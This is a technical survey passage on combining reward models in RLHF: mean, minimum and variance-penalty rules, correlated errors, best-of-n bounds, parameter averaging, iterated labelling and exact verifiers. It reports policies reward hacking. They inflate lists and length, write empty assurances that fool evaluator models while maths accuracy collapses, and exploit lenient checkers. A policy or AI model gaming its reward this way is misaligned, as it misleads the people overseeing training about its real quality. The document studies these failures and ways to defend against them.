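### The case for the minimum

If at least one candidate reward model doesn't overrate a response, the lowest score is at most the true reward. If every response the policy writes has such a model, even if it's a different model each time, the policy's average minimum score is a lower bound on its average true reward.

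Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, conclude that optimising the minimum score will not cause overoptimisation if at least one reward model does not overestimate the true reward. This is slightly too strong. The minimum score could rise from −4 to 0 while the true reward falls from 3 to 1, and the minimum would still be below the true reward throughout. The condition does rule out a policy with a high minimum score and a low true reward.

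Reward models with independent errors rarely all overrate the same response. If each of five models independently overrated a fifth of all responses, all five would overrate only about one response in 3,000. Best-of-n sampling with n = 12,500 would still produce about four such responses per prompt.

The minimum is less suitable when the candidates represent people who want different things. In the running example, after each candidate's scores are centred, the brief answer gets (0.69, −0.69) and the detailed one gets (−0.69, 0.69). If we add a vague answer that both candidates score at −0.3, the rule picks it because it has the highest minimum. But a policy that gives the brief and detailed answers equally often averages 0 on both candidates, so both groups of raters would do better with it on average. Applying the minimum to the policy's average scores, instead of to each response's scores,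 favours this mixed policy over the vague answer.

### Origins in inverse reward design

The idea of planning for the worst plausible reward comes partly from robotics. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as its definition. It assumes the designer had certain training environments in mind and was more likely to choose a reward function that produces good behaviour in them, as judged by the true reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

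In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot later meets lava, which covers 5% of the test map. Any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. Planning with the mean reward would ignore this uncertainty, for the reason Ramachandran and Amir gave. The robot instead samples possible rewards and chooses the route whose worst score across the sample is highest.

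The robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions of the task. It did worse when a classifier had sorted each square of the map into one of the familiar terrains, which could make lava look like the target. Taking the minimum separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, which requires a single sampled reward to give every dangerous terrain a low value.

The arbitrary additive constant in each reward was a problem here, as it is for the minimum of several reward models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point to be measured against, and the best one in their tests was the average behaviour from training. If the reference for a language model is a single response, the minimum scores a new response above it only if every candidate reward model does.

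Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They also say the method can't be expected to work unless the possible rewards include a reasonable approximation to the true one.

### When the truth lies outside the set

That last condition matters most in the open setting. If the true reward is one of the candidates, or any weighted average of them, a policy's true value is at least the lowest of its average scores under the candidates. A developer who maximises that lowest score therefore knows the policy's true value will be no lower.

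When the true reward is outside the set, the guarantee weakens by the amount that all the candidates overrate the policy's responses. Let δ(x, y) be the amount by which the minimum score exceeds the true reward, or 0 if it doesn't. Then

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[min_k r_k] − E_π[δ].

The averages are over the trained policy's responses, so measuring δ on the starting policy's responses can be very misleading. In the earlier example of rare flawed responses, suppose every candidate scored them at 5 instead of −5. They would add only 0.01 to the average of δ under the starting policy, but 8.1 under a policy that writes them 81% of the time. Subtracting a safety margin of 10 from every score would technically restore the guarantee, but training would still produce the same policy.

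Penalties for disagreement depend on a similar assumption. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the disagreement among models and among annotators. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on small grid worlds and simulated robots. The assumption fails when the models and annotators all make the same mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead bases the penalty on how unfamiliar a response is.

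Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the candidate reward models' errors average out to zero, the true reward of a policy trained on the mean of n candidates approaches the best possible at a rate of 1/√n. If the candidates share a bias, the policy instead converges to the one that the biased mean would produce.

### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect three of the rules. Imagine an adversary who can move weight towards the candidates that score a response lowest, but pays a price τ for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

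−τ · log[(1/K) Σ exp(−r_k/τ)].

If τ is very large, the adversary barely changes the weights, and the result is close to the mean. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. Response B from the table scores 2.2 at τ = 10 and 0.4 at τ = 1, while A always scores 2, so the rule switches from B to A when τ falls below about 7.6.

Expanding the formula for large τ gives r̄ − s²/(2τ) plus smaller terms, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). The match is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but otherwise the penalty can be too severe. At τ = 1, the penalty gives B a score of −6, although no model scored B below 0. The full formula never goes below the lowest score, and it does not reject a response that every model rates at least as high as the alternative.

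Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a single low score dominates the full formula when τ is small. But the variance is hard to estimate from a few models, and with five its relative error is about 71%.

They suggest setting τ equal to the KL penalty β, which gives λ = 1/(2β), though they note that the two parameters serve different purposes and needn't be equal. This can produce an extreme λ. For a β of 0.01, λ is 50, a hundred times the value that worked well for Coste and colleagues. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't test which setting gives better policies.

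### Experiments with simulated raters

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The team then trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. Most of the reward models had 44 million parameters. In half of the experiments, the team flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

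The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Combining the five reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result of optimising a single model. Taking the minimum or penalising variance never led to overoptimisation, while taking the mean did so only with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy clearly worse. With noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty, which helps explain the difference. Optimising the mean apparently led the policy towards responses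 like B.

Selecting a single model by validation loss would have been an unreliable alternative, because the model with the highest loss didn't overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

The final policies' win rates give a more modest picture of the gap between the rules. The table compares them, in percent, with policies optimised against single reward models, using noisy labels:

| Method and size of each reward model | Mean | Variance penalty |
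|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500, 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-12,500, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-12,500, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The gap is usually small for best-of-n, even though the mean's gold score has passed its peak. For PPO, the gap is 7 to 8 points, though the standard deviations are more than 3 points.

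### Experiments with human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries and dialogue, and combined them in groups of five. The models in each group differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. They scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons.

For summaries, with reward models of 3 billion parameters and n = 64, the mean of five models with different pretraining beat the starting policy 90% of the time. The mean of five that differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3% of the time, and single models won 85.3% on average. This table shows the win rates, in percent, for each rule with different pretraining:

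| Rule | Summaries, 220 million | Summaries, 3 billion | Dialogue, 220 million | Dialogue, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 68.5 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 79.2 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |

The mean did best in three of the four columns. The cautious rules did slightly better only for summaries with the smallest models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect the models' scores varied more. Every rule beat the average single model in every column.

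Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and no rule prevented overoptimisation. With the smallest models on dialogue, halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.75 to 1.22 for the mean. The score fell more for the mean minus the standard deviation, the more cautious rule, from 1.70 to 0.64, and most for single models, from 1.03 to −0.35. Overoptimisation was greater when measured by a second judge, a language model that had not seen the comparisons. Some responses still scored highly because all five models overrated them.

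### Why the two studies disagree about the mean

One likely reason is that the studies applied different amounts of optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n experiments stopped at n = 64, or 3.2 nats, while Coste and colleagues' reached 8.4 nats.

Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Five reward models score every response correctly, except that each independently overrates one response in 1,000 by 10 points. A lone error adds 2 points to the mean but has no effect on the median or the minimum. At n = 64, best-of-n with the mean returns an overrated response on about 11% of prompts, and the average true reward is 2.2, compared with 2.3 using the median or minimum. At n = 12,500, it returns an overrated response on about 80% of prompts, and the average true reward is 2.7, compared with 3.9.

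The mean works best when errors are ordinary noise. If each candidate reward model's errors are normally distributed, independent and as variable as the true reward, the combined score's correlation with the true reward is 0.91 for the mean, 0.88 for the median and 0.83 for the minimum. The minimum does worst because it depends on whichever candidate has the most negative error, and that error varies from response to response.

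The labels probably matter too. Randomly flipped labels lead each model to memorise different mistakes, and a cautious rule catches these isolated errors. Human raters' mistakes are less random, and a preference for longer answers, for example, affects all the models. Different pretraining also makes the models' errors more varied, so averaging cancels more of them. The studies differ in labels, models and judges, so they don't show how much each factor contributes.

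A developer can find out which case applies by using the best-of-n estimate from the previous section, which works for any rule that combines scores. Once every candidate has scored the sampled responses, comparing the mean, the median, the minimum and several values of λ takes only arithmetic. For reinforcement learning, the developer should again make the comparison at equal KL divergence.

### Averaging parameters

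In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the parameters of several reward models, rather than their scores, to produce a single network. They fine-tune the models from the same pretrained model, with slightly different settings and the data in different orders. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models.

If the reward models differed only in their last layer, averaging their parameters would be identical to averaging their scores, because the score is a linear function of that layer's parameters. For whole networks, it approximates averaging the scores, and it works only because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models close together. Averaging the parameters of networks trained from scratch generally fails.

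Averaging reward models' parameters approximates averaging their scores, and may even work better. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues show that if a fraction p of training runs learn to use a feature, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging the parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore has about 20 times the influence of one that 20% learn under parameter averaging, compared with 4.5 times under score averaging. This suppresses the quirks of individual runs, including memorised mistakes. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the parameter average reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the score average and was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

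A policy trained to write summaries using a reward model made by averaging the parameters of six others won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on the best single reward model, as judged by the language model that had labelled the training data. Averaging more models delayed overoptimisation but didn't prevent it, and ten models gave no higher peak than six. Score averaging was tested with only two models, to save computation, so the cleanest comparison between the methods uses two models each. Parameter averaging also did better in that comparison.

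Unlike score averaging, parameter averaging leaves no disagreement between models to measure, and it can't combine models with different architectures or different pretraining. It therefore can't be used on the ensembles that performed best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. A developer with several pretrained models could average parameters within each group that shares its pretraining, then combine the groups' scores. Ramé and colleagues expect parameter averaging to preserve any bias common to all the runs, such as a preference for longer summaries.

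### A newer comparison

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tested the rules again with PPO, using human comparisons and reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. Their method copies part of each layer into eight parallel "experts", trains them on the comparisons and averages them back into one ordinary network. GPT-4.1 nano judged policies trained with this method against policies trained on the mean, minimum or variance-penalised score of four reward models.

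| Opponent | Fu and Xue's method won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The mean was the strongest opponent and the minimum the weakest. A version of their method that used fewer experts at a time during training beat the minimum and the variance penalty but lost to the mean, 11.8% to 17.1%. This is indirect evidence, since they didn't compare the three rules' policies with each other, but it agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' results. Their method with more experts generally had higher gold scores during training than parameter averaging.

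Fu and Xue's merged network ran as fast as a single reward model. They caution that the ranking of the rules may not hold for larger models, because they tested only small and medium-sized ones.

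## Errors that all the candidates share

In the last section's example, the median, the minimum and the penalties rejected response B because two of the three models scored it correctly. Here, a new response C replaces the old one. All three models score it at 4, but its true value is −1.

| Rule | A (truly 2) | B (truly 0) | C (truly −1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Median | 2 | 0 | 4 | C |
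| Minimum | 2 | 0 | 4 | C |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2 | −6 | 4 | C |
| Mean − standard deviation | 2 | −1.2 | 4 | C |

Every rule picks C, the worst response. The penalties don't lower C's score, because all the models give it the same score. Changing the weights doesn't help, since any weights that sum to one give A a score of 2 and C a score of 4. A router would fail too, because every model scores C above A.

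### How correlation limits averaging

Most errors are neither as isolated as the one on B nor as unanimous as the one on C. Afrin and Shihab describe the range in between with ρ, the average correlation between the candidates' errors. Suppose each of K reward models has errors with mean zero and variance σ². The error of the mean score is ē = (1/K) Σ e_k. Its variance is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

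Var(ē) = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²]/K² = σ²(1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K).

If ρ is 0, averaging cuts the variance to σ²/K, and if ρ is 1, it changes nothing. The effective size of the ensemble is the number of independent models whose mean would be equally accurate:

K_eff = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.67 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82, and no number is worth more than 2.

As the models' errors become more correlated, their mean score becomes less accurate, but the models also disagree less. A developer who tracked only disagreement would therefore conclude that the scores had become more reliable. If each model has error variance σ², each pair of models has error correlation ρ, and the scores share a common zero, the variance of the K scores for a response averages σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K. When ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in a set of five models, this variance falls from 0.4σ² to 0.08σ²,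 while the error variance of their mean rises from 0.6σ² to 0.92σ².

### Correlations between real models

Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four reward models, built on three families of base model, using a reward model from a fourth family as the reference. Because these errors were correlated, the four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

Larger measurements come from language-model judges, which are ordinary language models prompted to assess a text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven families how two sentences were related, on questions that 100 people had also answered. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the first five to nearly 2.0. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right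 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 judges on similar questions and again found that they were worth about two independent votes. The distribution of the judges' answers also matched the distribution of people's answers about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. They extrapolate that adding unlimited judges of the same kind would improve this number by only about 4% to 6%.

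More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of responses from RewardBench. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

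These judges mostly gave verdicts instead of scores, so their correlations may not carry over exactly to reward models. But they suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is realistic, even among models from different developers.

### How far best-of-n overrates its choice

Best-of-n sampling favors responses with positive errors. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for candidates whose mean error is zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. On average, the mean score overrates the chosen response by at most

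√(2v log n).

The proof is short. Let z_i be the mean score's error on response i. For any λ > 0,

E[max z_i] ≤ (1/λ) · log Σ E[exp(λz_i)] ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2.

The first step works because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all the exponentials. The second uses the tail assumption, E[exp(λz_i)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2). Setting λ = √(2 log n / v) gives the bound. The errors on different responses don't have to be independent.

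Suppose σ² = 1, the errors are normal and n = 1,000. A single reward model then overrates the chosen response by at most 3.72 points on average. For the mean of five models, the limit is 1.66 points if their errors are independent and 2.88 if the errors have correlation ρ = 0.5. With an unlimited number of models at the same correlation, the limit is still 2.63.

The limit depends heavily on the assumption about tails. In the earlier example of rare flawed responses, the precise model's errors have a mean square of only 0.29. Using that as v gives a limit of 2.0 points at n = 1,000, but the model overrates the chosen responses by about 6.3 points. An error of 10 points on one response in 1,000 is much too large for a normal distribution with that variance. The assumption holds only if v is at least about 7, which gives a limit of 10 points, as large as the rare error. Afrin and Shihab warn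 that an estimated variance alone doesn't justify the bound.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

No analysis of the three models' scores can show that response C is bad. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Leaving aside the constants for each prompt, we can write each score as r_k = r* + e_k. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Now suppose that the true reward is really r* + h and that candidate k's error is really e_k − h. Its score is then

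(r* + h) + (e_k − h) = r* + e_k = r_k.

The scores are the same as before, so everything a developer could compute from them is too, including the disagreement among them. But the error of the mean score has changed by −h. For response C, the three scores fit a true value of 4 with no errors just as well as a true value of −1 with an error of 5 in each score.

Human labels rule out some choices of h, because they reveal something about the true reward of the responses that raters compared. On other kinds of response, such as those that only optimisation produces, h can still be almost anything.

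Some statistical methods separate quality from shared bias without labels, but only by assuming a particular structure for both. Afrin and Shihab tested one such method, CARE, on grade-school maths problems. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each problem from a small language model, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. The mean score picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, CARE for 9.2%, the minimum for 10.8% and the best single model for 7.5%. With only 120 problems, no other rule was clearly better or worse than the mean.

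### What a larger ensemble converges to

The ensemble theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, mentioned in the last section, treats the reward models as independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs with different random seeds. Let r̄(x, y) now be the average score over all the models that this process could produce. As the number of models K grows, the expected true reward of the policy trained on their mean converges to that of the policy that is optimal for r̄:

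E_π(mean of K models)[r*] → E_π(r̄)[r*], with a gap that shrinks like 1/√K.

The limit is only as good as r̄, so it keeps any bias that all the training runs share. The theorem assumes that all scores are bounded and that training finds the exact optimum of the reward minus the KL penalty.

Suppose different runs give the rare flawed responses different scores, but the average over runs is 5, the same as the precise model's score. If the runs score ordinary responses much as the precise model does, averaging a large ensemble at β = 0.5 leads to a policy that writes flawed responses about 81% of the time. A single run might lead to a better or worse policy, so averaging makes the result more predictable, but the result is still bad.

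The rate of 1/√K can also be misleading for small ensembles. The gap is proportional to a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M = 5 and β = 1, this upper limit is about 22,000.

### Habits that whole ensembles reward

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors in policies trained on the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining. They found five habits that the ensemble failed to prevent:

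- In dialogue, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%. The same happened with three of the five reward models on their own.
- Summaries trained for general quality became twice as long.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the original text also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- They also left out more numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims has fewer that can be wrong.

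Lists were about equally common in the responses raters chose and those they rejected, so raters showed no obvious preference for them. The summaries raters chose were slightly longer and contained slightly more copying, but training greatly exaggerated both differences.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from that data. Training can move the policy toward responses for which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An ensemble can have higher win rates than its members and still share their errors.

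These measurements show how common the habits became, but not how much they lowered the true reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests showed that people often like lists, so they may have welcomed some of the added ones.

Maths problems allow a more direct test, because the answers are known. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K without giving it the answers. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". When the model being trained was also the evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct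 answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had learned to produce kinds of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

This is a fairly demanding test of a panel, because averaging log-probabilities gives a single low probability a lot of influence. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 74.5%, but the average log-probability corresponds to only 31%. However, one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, and the training loss had no KL penalty, so the policy could move a long way from its starting point.

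### More varied candidates

One way to reduce shared errors is to choose candidates that are less likely to make them. Suppose five reward models have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so that their mean has an error variance of 0.6. Adding any number of similar models can't bring it below 0.5. But adding a single model with twice the error variance, whose errors are uncorrelated with the others', brings the plain average of all six down to

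(25 · 0.6 + 2)/36 = 0.47.

The added model is much less accurate than the others, but adding it helps more than adding any number of better models that share the others' errors.

Using reward models with different pretraining can make their errors more varied. Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models favour different values. If a set contained only Llama-based models, their extra weight on achievement would be a shared error that nobody could detect from the scores. Adding Gemma-based models would turn part of that error into disagreement, which averaging can reduce. The difference between the families may not disappear with larger models. In the language models themselves, Christian and colleagues found that the gap between the families' preferences for "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size.

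Judges from different companies can still make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading judges from different companies (0.42) as among those from one company (0.40). The correlation between a leading judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Combining six leading judges with five open-weight ones raised the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three leading judges from different companies reached 93.3%, so more independence doesn't always make up for weaker members.

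Li and colleagues likewise found that the most accurate judges were often redundant. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. They removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The researchers' measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

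Pretraining several models from scratch is expensive, as Eisenstein and colleagues note. Downloading reward models from different families is much cheaper, but the developer then has to put their scores on a common scale and run all of them. Measuring the correlation of the models' errors on a small set of trusted labels, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, is better than inferring it from the models' origins.

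### Labels on the policy's own outputs

The developer can also ask people to judge the trained policy's responses. Suppose the combined score predicts that raters will prefer the new policy's responses to the old one's 90% of the time, but they actually do only 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so even this small sample would show that the candidates jointly overrate the new responses.

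Repairing the reward models takes more labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a reward model and then trained a policy on it. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the reward models were much smaller.

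Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, and the gold scores rose. For most versions of the method, the gains became small after three rounds, and every version still had a little overoptimisation after four. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, but the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

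Human raters, unlike a gold model, can share the candidates' mistakes. If the reward models all give high scores to confident answers with invented sources, and the raters don't check whether the sources exist, the raters will keep marking those answers as good however many labels are collected. Raters need the time and expertise to check the sources in these comparisons.

### Exact checks

A program that checks answers doesn't share the reward models' biases. Rentschler and Roberts used known answers as a partial check, including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the training problems. Accuracy then stayed stable during the long training that had previously ended in collapse. With answers for 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly. They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The result comes from one dataset with short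 numerical answers, so it doesn't show that 1% is enough elsewhere.

Training on a checker that is only slightly too lenient can still lower a policy's true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers used tasks whose rules are executable programs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on deliberately flawed versions of the checker and scored every response with the exact version. Training on an overly lenient checker gave a lower true reward than training on the exact one in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. The policy exploited a second lenient checker, which had a different structure, even more.

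Even an exact check can provide little training signal if it covers only the final outcome. In the same experiment, outcome-only rewards levelled off within a few steps, after which the policy could learn almost nothing more from them.

A more accurate verifier can still help on the many tasks that have no exact check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two language-model verifiers, which check responses against lists of criteria. One agreed with a separate reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the other on 92%. The panel's score for the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200. Its score for the policy trained with the stronger verifier was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. The comparison can't reveal errors that the panel shares with the stronger verifier.

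### Two quality measures instead of one

To estimate the size of a shared error, the developer needs some outside measure of quality, such as expert ratings. But a single noisy measure makes the shared error look larger than it is. Suppose the measure is q_1 = r* + η_1, where η_1 is noise with variance τ². Comparing candidate k with it gives an apparent error of

r_k − q_1 = e_k − η_1.

Every candidate's apparent error contains the same −η_1, so this term looks exactly like a mistake they all share. It raises the apparent error variance of the mean score to Var(ē) + τ² but doesn't change the disagreement between the candidates.

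Wrong labels have the same effect on measurements of judges. Suppose three judges make independent errors and each disagrees with the label on 8% of pairs. If 4% of the labels are wrong, the judges' apparent errors will correlate at about 0.43. Some of the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among leading judges could therefore come from the benchmark. They found little change when they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, but they used the ten open-weight judges, which were wrong much more often, so bad labels have less effect on their measured correlation.

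Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use a second measure, q_2 = r* + η_2, and take the covariance between the two sets of apparent errors:

Cov(ē − η_1, ē − η_2) = Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η_1) − Cov(ē, η_2) + Cov(η_1, η_2).

If the last three terms are zero, only the true error variance remains. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625 and each measure had noise with a variance of 1, a single measure gave an estimate of 1.626 and the pair gave 0.623.

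The method relies on these assumptions, which must hold for each prompt:

- Each measure equals the true reward plus an error that averages zero, on the same scale as the candidates' scores.
- The errors of the two measures are uncorrelated with each other.
- Neither measure's errors are correlated with the candidates' errors.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose all the candidates and the first measure overrate long answers by the same amount. That bias cancels out of ē − η_1, so the covariance doesn't include it, even if the second measure is perfect.

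Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a held-out judge, rather than two similar language models. They compared two held-out reward models from different families as possible measures. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must be a poor measure of quality on those prompts.

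In practice, the developer takes m pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same prompt. For each measure ℓ, let Δ_i^(ℓ) be the difference between the two responses' values of (mean score − q_ℓ). This removes the constants for each prompt, and the estimate is

v̂ = (1/2m) Σ Δ_i^(1) · Δ_i^(2).

A guarantee needs an upper limit on the variance as well as an estimate. Afrin and Shihab derive one that assumes known limits on the scores and measures but not normal errors. They tried it on maths problems with 80 pairs, using exact answers as one measure and a held-out reward model as the other. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was no better than the limits they had assumed. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

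With fewer pairs, a developer can still use v̂ as a rough estimate. The estimate applies only to responses like those in the sample, so the developer should repeat the measurement as training changes the policy.
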